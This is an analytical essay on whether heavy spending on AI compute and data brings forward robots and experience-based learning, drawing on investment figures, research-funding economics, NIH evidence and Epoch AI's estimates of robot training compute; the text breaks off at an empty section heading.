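# Does heavy investment in AI compute and data bring forward machines that learn through a body or through experience?

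## The question, and where the money goes

Embodied intelligence is the ability of a machine with a body, such as a robot, a vehicle or a drone, to perceive, decide and act in the physical world. Experiential learning is learning mainly from the results of the system's own actions, in software or in the world, rather than from records of human behaviour. Researchers have pursued both since the early decades of artificial intelligence (AI). But most AI investment in the 2020s has gone to large language models, which learn first from text, pictures and code that people made and do their work on computers. Technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, largely for these models, and investors put tens of billions more into robots. Some researchers expect spending on this scale to bring AI into the physical world within a few years. Others think this requires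 a new idea that money alone will not produce.

Embodied intelligence and experiential learning overlap, but a machine can have one without the other. Some laundry-folding robots are built by hiring operators to steer the arms by remote control (teleoperation) through thousands of shirts, then fitting a model to the recordings. Such a robot has a body but learns almost nothing from its own experience, because the model doesn't change when the robot drops a sleeve. AlphaGo Zero, a program that the company DeepMind presented in 2017, learned from experience without a body. Starting from the rules of the board game Go, it played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days and adjusted its play according to who won. A folding robot that starts from the recordings, practises on its own and keeps what worked combines the two. The money goes to operators' wages for demonstrations, to chip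 time for self-play, and to hours on real machines for practice, which also needs someone present to unfold the shirts between attempts.

### A comparison of two dates

Investment brings a machine forward if the machine arrives earlier than it would have with less investment. Measuring this requires a milestone specific enough for anyone to check, such as a robot that clears the table and loads the dishwasher in a kitchen it has never been in, succeeds nineteen times out of twenty, and costs less per hour than a cleaner. T₁ is the date such a robot arrives with the spending now under way, and T₀ is the date it would arrive with less. We will only ever observe T₁. The effect of the spending is T₀ − T₁, so if the robot comes in 2033 and would otherwise have come in 2037, the spending brought it forward by four years.

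"Less" also needs a number, and zero is a poor baseline because nobody proposes it. One candidate is the level of 2020, when robotics companies worldwide raised a little under $5 billion, according to PitchBook figures in HeadTopics' *ロボット・フィジカルAI企業の資金調達、2026年上半期に334億ドルで2025年通年を上回る*. Another baseline keeps all the robotics money and removes only the boom in data centres. The two could give answers many years apart, so people can disagree about whether "the investment" matters merely because they have different baselines in mind.

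Robots improved quickly in the same years that spending rose, but that proves little without T₀, because the progress may have attracted the spending. F-Prime's *State of Robotics 2026* (2026), a venture firm's survey of its own market, attributes the tripling of investment in general-purpose robots to the disruption that AI brought. On that account, investors were responding to progress that others had already funded.

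The progress may instead have come from other industries. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* traces better robot limbs to motors from the consumer drone industry and batteries from electric cars. It also reports that the average price of humanoid robots from Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025, just as investment in humanoid robots arrived. Either cheap parts from other industries or bigger orders from newly funded robot companies would lower prices this way, so the timing doesn't show which was responsible.

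Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* explains that Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. One year's results therefore depend a good deal on the previous year's commitments.

### Moravec's paradox and the case for scale

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in his book *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could already play draughts or do well on intelligence tests, while nobody could give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Skills that are easy for people can be the hardest for machines. Moravec attributed this to evolution. Animals have had hundreds of millions of years to refine seeing, balancing and grasping, and people do these things without noticing how much calculation they involve. Abstract reasoning is recent, and it feels hard because humans are not very good at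 it. A second explanation, more common now, is that people have written down a great deal of reasoning but almost nothing about physical skills, such as how hard to squeeze a wet glass.

These explanations bear on money in different ways. If the trouble is the sheer quantity of calculation, cheaper and more plentiful chips should wear it down, and Moravec himself thought so: he extended the falling price of computing and expected a personal computer to match a human brain by about 2030. If the trouble is missing records, somebody has to go out and make them. The paradox is an observation about past machines and carries no guarantee about future ones, but it has not gone away. On RoboWild, a benchmark of 341 varied tasks in simulated physical environments, the best model that its makers tested completed 13.28%, according to Minfin's *Кінець шоу з гуманоїдами* (2026). (Industrial robots, which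 repeat a few known movements, do far better than that at their own jobs.)

The hope that spending will help rests largely on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). For a standard language model, a rule of thumb is C ≈ 6ND, where C is the training compute, N is the number of adjustable values in the model (its parameters) and D is the number of word-pieces it trains on. Each parameter takes part in about six operations per word-piece, two to make a prediction and four to work out the correction. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion word-pieces therefore needs about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Dividing that by the number of operations a dollar buys gives a price, which makes compute the easiest research input to buy in bulk. Robot models have so far used much less compute than the largest language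 models.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error or success to the amount of data, compute or model size. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI published the best-known early ones in 2020. In their fit, a language model's prediction error falls roughly as compute, C, raised to the power −0.05, provided that data and model size grow too. Ten times the compute then cuts the error by about 11%, and a hundred times cuts it by about 21%. Such curves gave companies a reason to spend because the gains, though small, were predictable and held as budgets multiplied many times over. Budgets grew so fast because each further 11% cut took ten times as much compute as the last. But lower prediction error on text doesn't establish that a robot can clean a kitchen. Researchers have to fit a separate curve to robot data and check that task success follows it.

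Investors are already betting on the outcome. The investment firm Activant Capital sees the central question as whether robotic intelligence can scale as language models did. It notes that Figure, which makes humanoid robots, was worth $39 billion in May 2026. FANUC, the largest maker of industrial robots, was worth about $36 billion, with about $5.5 billion in annual revenue and over a million units installed.

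Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial, using a reward signal to score the outcomes. The system has a policy, a rule that turns each situation into an action. It repeatedly acts, collects rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and changes the policy to raise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number slightly below one that makes early rewards count for more than late ones. This is the main technique behind experiential learning, which David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading figures in the field, expect to overtake human data as the source of AI's progress. AlphaGo Zero learned this way, and AI companies now apply the method to language models on programming and mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. In software, more chips allow more trials. A robot that folds one shirt every two minutes without a break would need over eighteen years to fold 4.9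 million, so getting more trials from robots means paying for more of them, or for a simulation good enough to practise in.

### The sums

By far the largest sums go to data centres. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculates from company accounts that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together made more than $210 billion of capital expenditures (purchases of long-lived assets, here mostly chips, servers and buildings) in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* cites Financial Times figures of $207 billion, up from $113 billion a year before. Most of the gap between the two totals comes from Amazon, for which Fitzgerald also counts finance leases. The companies' own guidance for all of 2026 totals $720 billion to $740 billion.

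All four expect to spend more in 2027. Fitzgerald thinks a combined total of $1 trillion is likely, and Bank of America's estimate for the large cloud companies goes as high as $1,163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. SpaceX, the rocket company that also builds the Colossus data centres in Tennessee, plans to increase its spending from $88.1 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027. These plans could still shrink. Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more in the third quarter than their businesses brought in, and the shares of all three fell after they reported their results.

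Not all of this is AI spending. Amazon's cloud division took only $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in the quarter. Companies also use the same chips for research and for answering customers' questions. The best evidence of how a company divides its spending between the two is the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026 ahead of selling shares to the public. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, nearly four times the $2.33 billion of a year earlier. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of that, about two thirds, went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models, and that $2.38 billion went on serving paying customers. One laboratory's split is weak evidence for the industry, and OpenAI, the obvious comparison, filed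 its own prospectus confidentially.

Anthropic's future commitments are much larger and much less certain. One estimate is in the title of Forlini (2026), *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Reuters put the figure at no less than $518 billion over a decade and MarketWatch at up to $807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* notes that Anthropic blacked out the total in the public filing, and the estimates mix binding contracts with optional spending in different ways. Adding any of them to the capital spending above would double-count some of the money, because Anthropic rents much of its capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and its payments help fund buildings already in their totals.

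Investment in robotics is harder to count because trackers define a robot company differently. The narrowest useful category is general-purpose robotics, which covers companies that build humanoids or robot foundation models (models trained on broad data and then adapted to many robot tasks). Wider counts include self-driving cars, surgical robots and weapons. F-Prime's survey covers the Americas, Europe and Israel, so it leaves out China. An update to the survey gives a higher figure for the same year, and Faisal (2026), in *Robotics Funding Is Set to Nearly Triple in 2026 to $60.7 Billion*, describes that update as global. A3, a trade association, uses the start-up database Crunchbase in its newsletter *Early Roomba lore, robotics funding rises, and Waymo invades more cities*. Keay (2026), in *Solid investment across the board in robotics sectors*, includes biotechnology and construction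 robots.

| Count | What it covers | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-Prime | Humanoids and robot foundation models, without China | $6.1bn | |
| McKinsey, in Minfin | General-purpose robotics | about $9bn | about $21bn, January to August |
| Crunchbase, in A3 | Robotics start-ups | $10.4bn, to early November | |
| F-Prime | All robotics, without China | $20.4bn | |
| F-Prime's update, in Faisal | All robotics | $22.1bn | $60.7bn, projected |
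| PitchBook, in HeadTopics | Robotics and "physical AI", with defence | $28.7bn | $33.4bn, January to June |
| Keay | All robotics, broadly drawn | about $35bn | |

Totals for 2025 differ by a factor of more than three, even among counts meant to cover the whole industry, but the trackers agree that funding is rising. F-Prime counts $0.1 billion for humanoids and robot foundation models in 2021, $2.0 billion in 2024 and $6.1 billion in 2025. In November 2026, Agile Robots and Genesis AI each announced $500 million in funding. The broader totals need more care because they also cover defence robots and self-driving cars. In F-Prime's count for 2025, defence robots drew $6.3 billion, slightly more than general-purpose ones, and the 2026 totals include a $5 billion round for the weapons maker Anduril and a $16 billion round for the self-driving car company Waymo. F-Prime also finds that rounds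 of $50 million or more account for all the growth of the last two years, while early-stage funding, where an unfamiliar idea would normally start, has stayed flat for five years.

Investment in robotics is small beside spending on data centres. The Turkish market report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* puts the four technology companies' spending at $496.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $257.4 billion in the same months of 2025. Comparing monthly averages of these sums and McKinsey's estimates, investors put about five cents into general-purpose robotics in 2026 for every dollar of the four companies' capital spending, up from a little under three cents in 2025. PitchBook's wider count, which includes defence, would raise the 2026 figure to about ten cents. Anthropic alone spent about as much on compute for research and internal use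 in six months as F-Prime counted in investment in all humanoid and robot-model companies in 2025.

The ratio is rough, with errors in both directions. A robotics company that raises a billion dollars may take years to spend it, whereas capital expenditure is money already spent, so robotics' true share of current spending is probably lower. But venture totals leave out what large companies spend on their own robot projects, such as Tesla's conversion of car production lines at its Fremont factory to build its Optimus humanoid. None of these uncertainties is big enough to close a gap of roughly ten or twenty to one.

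Most of the money, then, can bring robots forward only indirectly, through chips, training methods, and language models that robots can also use. Some benefit does reach robots this way. Hindustan Times reports that Astra, an OpenAI language model not designed for the physical world, taught itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge when given a robot arm to control and video from the robot's point of view. That is only one picture, and the same article warns that it is much easier to make a robot that can do a task once than one that can do it hundreds of times a day for years.

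## How research spending turns into progress, and how much

How far spending moves a date depends on how much faster research goes when people put more money into it. Economists who study growth describe this with a research production function, a formula that turns research effort into new knowledge:

dA/dt = δ · S^λ · A^φ

A is the stock of knowledge in a field, and dA/dt is how fast it grows. S is research effort, meaning the people and equipment at work. The constant δ (delta) sets the overall productivity of research.

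The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much the pace of progress rises when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace. If λ is below 1, doubling the effort raises the pace by less, because some of the added effort duplicates other work, as when two companies develop the same gripper in secret, or goes to weaker projects, as when a funder that has backed the ten best proposals moves on to the eleventh. With λ at 0.5, doubling the effort raises the pace by 41%. Empirical studies usually report a funding elasticity, the percentage change in research output for a 1% change in research spending. This elasticity equals λ if each added dollar buys as much effort as the last. If salaries rise along with budgets, the elasticity is lower than λ, because part of the added money goes to paying the same people more.

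The exponent φ (phi) describes how earlier discoveries affect later ones. When φ is above zero, existing knowledge makes the next discovery easier, as the microscope did for biology. When it is below zero, the next discovery takes more work because the easy ones have already been made. At zero the two effects cancel, and a given effort adds the same amount of knowledge every year. But technologists usually measure progress in percentages, and the threshold for steady percentage growth is 1. Dividing the formula by A gives a growth rate of δ·S^λ·A^(φ−1). When φ is below 1, this rate falls as knowledge grows, unless effort grows enough to make up for it.

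### A goal twenty years away

If a household robot would arrive in 20 years with flat spending, it requires 20 years' worth of additions to the stock of knowledge at that spending level. With φ set at zero to keep the arithmetic simple, each year adds δ·S^λ to the stock. If spending rises by a factor of m and the price of research effort stays the same, each year adds m^λ times as much, so the robot arrives in 20·m^(−λ) years.

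| | Tenfold spending | Hundredfold spending |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 2 years | 0.2 years |
| λ = 0.5 | 6.3 years | 2 years |
| λ = 0.25 | 11.2 years | 6.3 years |
| λ = 0.5, half the time incompressible | 13.2 years | 11 years |

The last row assumes that some work can't be sped up, such as running a robot for a year to see what wears out. Ten of the 20 years are therefore fixed, and tenfold spending shortens the other ten to 3.2. The robot takes at least ten years at any level of spending. Fixing half the time delays the robot by about seven years, compared with about five for cutting λ from 0.5 to 0.25.

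The value of φ doesn't affect the proportion by which extra spending shortens the wait for the robot. Rearranging the equation gives A^(−φ)·dA = δ·S^λ·dt. The left side, summed from today's knowledge to the knowledge the robot requires, is a fixed total, and research gets there once enough S^λ has accumulated. φ affects the size of that total, and so whether the robot is 20 or 60 years away at flat spending. Whatever that wait is, tenfold spending divides it by 10^λ. If the remaining discoveries are very hard, the robot will arrive later, but tenfold spending will also save more years. At λ = 0.5, it cuts a 60-year wait to 19 years. A sceptic who thinks money can't buy the missing idea at all is claiming that λ is close to zero.

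Flat spending is a poor description of the 2020s, though. Suppose the budget already doubles every year, and a one-time tenfold rise comes on top, after which the doubling continues. Every year's budget is then what it would otherwise have been ln(10)/ln(2) = 3.3 years later, and the robot arrives about 3.3 years sooner. With flat spending and λ = 0.5, the same tenfold rise saved 13.7 years. λ now hardly matters. For a goal 20 years away, the saving is 3.3 years at λ = 1 or 0.5 and 3.2 years at λ = 0.25. (It shrinks for nearer goals, to 2.4 years for one that is five years off at λ = 0.5.)

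Fitzgerald found that the big technology companies' capital spending grew 84% a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase in spending brings progress forward by only 3.8 years, because most of that progress would have come soon anyway. If the growth is about to stop, the flat-spending figures are the better estimate.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much the rise in robotics investment could have sped up progress. PitchBook's count of that investment grew nearly sixfold between 2020 and 2025. If all of the money had gone into research at constant prices, the pace of progress would now be nearly six times that of 2020 at λ = 1, about 2.4 times at λ = 0.5, and about 1.5 times at λ = 0.25. But much of it pays for factories, sales and inventory, so these figures are closer to upper limits.

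### Falling research productivity

The best-known evidence on the formula comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which compares long records of progress and research effort. They define research productivity as a field's growth rate divided by its effective number of researchers. That number is research spending divided by the wage of skilled workers, so that pay rises don't count as extra effort. Their main example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of more than 18. Effort also rose and productivity fell across the other industries, products and firms they examined.

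Transistor counts doubled about 21 times in the four decades or so that the data cover, so an 18-fold rise means that each doubling raised the research needed for the next one by only about 15%. With λ = 1, this gives φ of about 0.8, since 2^(1−0.8) is roughly 1.15. With λ = 0.5, it gives φ of about 0.9. Both fit the record equally well, because a long trend determines only the ratio of (1 − φ) to λ. But a tenfold budget would have made chips improve ten times as fast in the first case and about three times as fast in the second. So falling research productivity, which people often cite as a reason to doubt that spending works, doesn't show how much spending speeds up progress. It does imply that percentage gains should slow in a field with a flat budget.

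Some economists doubt that productivity has fallen. A short comment in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions the benchmark of constant percentage growth from a constant number of researchers. If a team of constant size adds one percentage point a year to a robot's success rate, the rate's annual growth falls from 10% when the robot succeeds one time in ten to 2% when it succeeds half the time. Productivity as Bloom and colleagues define it would fall by four fifths, even though the team's yearly gain had not changed.

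Data on American firms more directly challenge the claim that ideas are getting harder to find. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) find that firms now get more patents per unit of research input than they used to, and that the elasticity of patents to research input is flat or rising. Firms that increase their patenting still raise their labour productivity by about as much as they did decades ago, but the part of firms' growth that patents don't explain has declined. These findings suggest that the slowdown in growth comes from something other than invention. However, patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, because a minor patent counts as much as a major one and lawyers can split one invention into several patents.

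*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) reviews the argument and finds that critics have also disputed the objections to it. It lists at least five ways of measuring research productivity, which don't rise and fall together. It describes what the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan call a production-progress gap, in which the number of publications has grown by orders of magnitude over a century while measures of breakthroughs have stayed flat. Robotics could show the same gap, with papers and demonstration videos multiplying long before a robot can work unsupervised in a kitchen.

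### What happened when Congress doubled a research budget

The effects of research funding are easier to see when it rises suddenly than when it rises slowly. In 1998 the US Congress began to double the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of biomedical research, which grew from about $14 billion to $27 billion in 2003 and then stopped growing. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, examined the episode as a warning for other sciences. The increase was 76% after adjusting for general inflation, but 66% after adjusting for the cost of biomedical research, which rose faster than other prices.

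Much of the money went into bigger grants. The average annual budget of an R01, the standard NIH grant for an independent scientist, rose from $247,000 in 1998 to $388,000 by 2009, according to The Finch and Pea's *The state of R01 funding and how we got here* (2012). Freeman and Van Reenen's figures imply that the number of new R01 and equivalent awards rose by 19% between 1998 and 2003, far less than the budget did. Laboratories hired many more postdoctoral researchers, a large share of them from abroad, while the number of senior scientists running laboratories barely changed.

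The publication data don't clearly show that the extra money produced more research. The number of biomedical papers from American laboratories grew steadily after 1999, without a visible jump. Biology and medicine's share of American science and engineering articles didn't grow between 1995 and 2005, although their share of the basic research budget did. Freeman and Van Reenen don't conclude that the money was wasted. Most of the scientific community believed that it had sped up discovery, nobody knows how many papers there would have been without it, and a count of papers ignores their quality. The data also end only two years after the budget doubling did, and research can take years to publish.

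They attribute the weak response to adjustment costs, the disruption from hiring, training and equipping, which grows faster than the size of the change. If the disruption from new laboratories rises with the square of the number that open in a year, opening one a year for five years causes five units of disruption, while opening five in a single year causes 25. If trained scientists are also scarce, part of a sudden funding increase goes into higher wages for them. Both effects push the funding elasticity below λ in the short run, and both are smaller when a budget grows slowly.

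The end of the doubling also did damage. Real funding fell by 6.6% between 2004 and 2007, just as the people the doubling had drawn in were looking for grants and permanent jobs. For scientists who had already held NIH grants, the success rate of applications fell from 35% in 2003 to 24% in 2006. Applicants responded by applying more often, which took time away from research. *Be Careful What You Wish For*, a shorter account by the same two economists in *Issues in Science and Technology*, reports that by 2007 scientists submitted about two proposals for every award. It suggests that the competition may also have pushed researchers towards safer topics.

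Rapidly growing budgets might also make scientists more cautious. Lerchenmueller (2018), in the working paper *Does more money lead to more innovation?*, argues that larger investments lead scientists to choose average but more certain projects. He studies a multi-billion-dollar shift in the NIH budget and links the additional money to 14% fewer papers. His explanation fits this surprising result poorly, because safe projects should produce papers more reliably, even if the papers matter less.

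The NIH budget grew by about 14% a year during the doubling. Spending on AI data centres is growing several times faster, so steep adjustment costs would affect it more. But a company can build a data centre faster than a university can train a biologist, and these costs depend heavily on which input is slow to expand.

### Grants near the cut-off

The NIH doubling happened once and to a whole field, so there is nothing to compare it with. Comparing well-funded fields with poorly funded ones doesn't work well either, because agencies give more money to fields where discoveries already look likely. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) avoids this problem by using the NIH's funding rules. Committees score grant applications, and each NIH institute funds the ones assigned to it in order of rank until its money runs out. Applications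 just above and just below the cutoff are nearly alike in quality, so which of them get funded is close to luck.

The economists divided NIH research from 1980 to 2005 into 14,085 groups, each covering one disease, one scientific approach and one year. In each group they looked at the applications ranked within 25 places of the funding line. By chance alone, about half of those should succeed. If more than half did, the group had received a windfall. A windfall that merely reflected a promising field would also predict the group's funding in earlier or later years, and the economists checked that windfalls did not. Then they traced the patents that companies filed in related areas.

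An extra $10 million in NIH funding led to about 2.7 more private patents. The average group received $41 million and had 24.8 related patents, so the extra money raised its funding by about a quarter and its patents by 11%, an elasticity of 0.44. For patents that directly cite papers from NIH-funded work, the elasticity was 0.72. Half of the resulting patents were for diseases other than the one the money was meant for, so a study of that disease alone would have missed them. Data-centre spending would have to help robots through similar spillovers.

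The windfall estimates are imprecise. Both are statistically significant only at the 10% level, and the standard error implies a 95% range from about zero to 5.3 patents, or an elasticity from zero to 0.9. Azoulay and colleagues also made simpler comparisons between groups, with detailed controls for disease, science and year. These estimates are much more precise and give similar elasticities, 0.53 for related patents and 0.78 for patents that cite NIH work. The similarity between the two methods' results is reassuring, though the simpler method can't fully rule out that funding went to research that already looked promising.

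Studies of individual scientists find that output responds less strongly to funding. *Publication Outcome of Public Funding in Science*, which covers highly successful researchers, estimates that a 10% rise in a researcher's total funding produces about 3.3% more articles and lowers their average quality by about 1.1%. Dividing the same money among more grants also produces more articles of lower quality. A successful researcher has limited time, and each additional grant leaves less of it for the others. Funding new researchers instead could yield more, if enough good ones are available.

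Another approach is to estimate what would have been lost with a smaller budget. The Good Science Project describes a study that identified which NIH grants would have disappeared if the agency's budget had been 40% smaller. For 65 of 557 drugs, at least a quarter of the citations in their patents were to research funded by those grants. Even if none of the 65 would have existed without that research, a 40% budget cut would have eliminated 12% of the drugs, a ratio of 0.3 between the share of drugs lost and the share of funding cut. The count leaves out vaccines, gene therapies and medical devices, so the full loss would be larger. But some of the 65 might have reached patients anyway, later or by another route.

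With tenfold spending, a robot that would otherwise take 20 years would arrive in 9.4 years at an elasticity of 0.33, in 7.3 years at 0.44 and in 3.8 years at 0.72. None of the studies observed a rise close to tenfold. They compare researchers or research areas with somewhat more or less money, while the supply of scientists to the whole field stays about the same. One area can therefore grow by hiring from its neighbours, which an entire field can't do. For a gradual rise in spending, an elasticity of around 0.5 is a reasonable reading of the evidence, and the NIH doubling is a reason to assume a lower one for a sudden rise. Patents and papers are also only a loose measure of progress towards a working machine.

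Estimates of the economic return on research are much more favourable. Trade & Industry Development's *Government-Funded R&D Leads To Long-Term Economic Growth* reports that the economists Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens put the return on government-funded research outside defence at 140% to 210%. Estimates for private research are around 55%. Legal Planet's *How Trump's War on Research Hurts America* (2025) cites an estimate that each dollar spent on research returns about five dollars. It also cites a 2025 paper that found large and lasting effects on productivity when the government's share of research rises.

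Research spending can pay off well even when the elasticity is low and the date barely moves. If household robots were worth $200 billion a year to the economy, getting them six months earlier would be worth about $100 billion, no matter how much of the research was duplicated.

### The price of a change of direction

Robotics needs people who now work on something else. The economist Kyle Myers measured how much money it takes to get scientists to switch topics, using NIH grants that invite proposals on a set subject. According to the American Council on Science and Health's *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*, he compared the wording of each invitation with that of scientists' earlier papers, for grants between 2002 and 2009. The closer the match, the less a scientist would have to change to do the work. This let him measure how much more money it took to attract scientists whose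 earlier work was less similar, given how many others were competing.

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) concludes that getting scientists to move even to a marginally different topic takes a substantial amount of money. An earlier version, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), says that moving a scientist by one standard deviation, which it describes as a qualitatively small difference, requires four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year. The American Council on Science and Health gives a lower figure, an award about 65% larger than the scientist could have had for staying on the same topic. The two figures may refer to changes of different sizes. Part of the extra money covers new equipment, and part compensates for the scientist's own preferences.

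Scientists drawn to a topic by funding also tend to drift back to their earlier work. In LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), Myers describes comparing scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated budget limits. Those who won funding published more than those who didn't, and on topics closer to the funder's aims, but both effects faded after four to five years. A funder who wants a lasting change of direction may have to keep paying for it.

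The published study finds that more productive scientists tend to pursue the targeted grants, and their output may be worth more than the premium. There is also good reason to expect a smaller premium in AI. A professor with an NIH grant chooses her own questions, whereas a company can quickly move a team from chatbots to robots. Much of what the team knows about training large models would still be useful, but they would also need to learn how to build hardware such as a robotic hand.

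### When one input can't replace another

The production function treats research effort as a single quantity that money can increase. Real effort combines researchers, chips, data and, in robotics, machines to try things on. A bottleneck is an input that limits progress however much of the other inputs anyone adds. How tight it is depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how far people shift from one input to another when their relative price changes by 1%. Economists often use a formula in which σ is constant:

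Y = [½·K^ρ + ½·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here Y is the pace of progress, K is computing power and L is the work of researchers, each set at 1 today. The factors of ½ give both inputs equal weight. If ρ (rho) is below zero, Y approaches a ceiling of 2^(−1/ρ) when only one input grows without limit. The table shows how many times faster progress becomes when only one input grows.

| ρ | σ | Ten times the input | A thousand times | Unlimited |
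|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Both inputs enter the formula in the same way, so the table applies equally to adding chips to a fixed group of researchers and to adding researchers to a fixed stock of chips. AI specialists have argued mostly about the second case, because they want to know whether AI systems that do research could speed up AI software without more hardware. The research organisation Epoch AI argued that such systems would soon run short of computing power for experiments. It had no estimate of σ for AI research, so it pointed to other parts of the economy, such as American manufacturing, where economists have estimated about 0.7 for labour and capital. At that value, adding researchers without adding chips would make progress less than six times as fast,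 however many were added.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) disputes the comparison. Economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, usually based on data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two. Nobody has tested the formula over the enormous increases considered here. Estimates over longer periods are closer to zero, perhaps because firms eventually find ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Factory data also measure the effect of adding workers rather than improving them. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that making every researcher as good as a company's best would speed up progress sixfold.

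Forethought also argues that experiments are the scarce input and that chips matter only as a means of running them. An algorithm that needs half the computing power lets a laboratory run twice as many experiments on the same machines. In response to the possible objection that only experiments close to the size of the largest models count, Forethought says that algorithms have kept improving over the past ten years even though the world can now run fewer experiments of that size, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of chips. It concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, a range in which the ceiling is at least 32 and takes a long time to matter. Forethought describes this work as a rough research note.

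The paper is right to doubt the manufacturing figures, but its case for its own range is weaker. It rejects low values of ρ partly because a ceiling below ten or so seems implausible, but the ceiling is just ρ in other units, so this judgement assumes much of what is in dispute. Total computing power and the number of researchers also both grew greatly over the past decade, which may be why algorithms kept improving. That record can't show what happens when one of them stops growing.

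The argument about efficient experiments is weaker for robots. A better algorithm can halve the chips needed to train a robot, but the robot's arm still takes as long to fold a shirt. The algorithm reduces the time spent on physical trials only if it learns from fewer attempts or from simulation.

Applied to chips and robots, the formula shows how much lopsided spending limits progress. With equal weights and ρ at −0.4, having ten times as many chips but the same number of robots makes progress 2.4 times as fast. Doubling the number of robots as well makes it 3.9 times as fast, about the same as increasing the chips another tenfold without adding robots.

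## What more computing power does for robots

Extra chips speed up robot development only if researchers can use them, and so far robot builders have used few. Manipulation models control robots that grasp and move objects. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that in August 2025, training the largest of these models took about 1% as much compute as training the largest AI models in other fields.

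### The hundredfold gap

Epoch AI's trend lines put the compute of frontier models, the largest AI models of any kind, at 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in August 2025 and that of the largest robot models at 2.3 × 10²⁴, a ratio of about 100. For the robot line, Epoch AI gathered models from published lists, its own database and the suggestions of two robotics experts, and kept those whose makers had tested them on a real manipulation task. It could estimate the compute of 26. It then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of compute over time, using only the 14 models that ranked among the five largest to date when they appeared. It fitted the frontier line the same way. The robot line is uncertain, with a 90% interval from 5.7 × 10²³ to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the ratio could be anywhere from about 20 to nearly 400 even if the frontier line is exactly right.

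Much of the compute in the robot figures went into general training that came before the robot-specific training, because Epoch AI counts the whole training history of every parameter that affects the robot's actions. The figure for RT-2, a Google DeepMind model from 2023, therefore includes the compute used to train the vision-language model inside it, which takes in pictures and text and produces text. Robot-specific training uses much less. Among ten models that Epoch AI examined for this, the chipmaker NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.5 used the most, about 10²³ FLOP. Its total was 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, so more than four fifths came from earlier training. Grok 4, the largest known training run on Epoch AI's list, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 5,000 times as much as GR00T-N1.5's robot-specific training.

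Robot training on this scale is cheap for an industry that raises billions of dollars a year. At the conversion rate in NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act*, a review of recent robot models, 10²³ FLOP takes about 94,000 hours on one H100, a high-end chip. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour, that costs less than $300,000.

Epoch AI infers that robots are held back mainly by scarce data, and perhaps also by hardware, rather than by a lack of compute. Many of the strongest manipulation models come from laboratories that also train the largest language models and could have given robots more chips. Epoch AI thinks these laboratories couldn't have used more chips effectively. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect and consists of correspondence with experts and public comparisons of dataset sizes. A laboratory might instead keep its chips for language models because those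 already earn money.

The survey is also incomplete. For most of the robot models it found, Epoch AI couldn't estimate compute to within a factor of about 30, and it left many of them out, including Gemini Robotics. Google DeepMind built Gemini Robotics on a frontier Gemini model, so the counting rule would include all of Gemini's training compute, which might shrink the gap considerably.

The robot training runs published since the survey ended in July 2025 are no larger. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 9.5 × 10²² FLOP for a robot model from Meta, about the same as GR00T-N1.5's robot-specific training 16 months earlier. NVIDIA estimates about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP for DreamZero, excluding the training of the video model it started from. Companies may have made larger runs in private. Dyna Robotics (2026) trained its DYNA-2 model on over a million hours of video,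 and Activant Capital describes models from the start-up Generalist AI with more than 7 billion parameters, but neither gives a figure in FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used for frontier language models grows about fivefold a year. If that has continued, the gap between those models and the known robot runs has widened.

### What the unused compute could do

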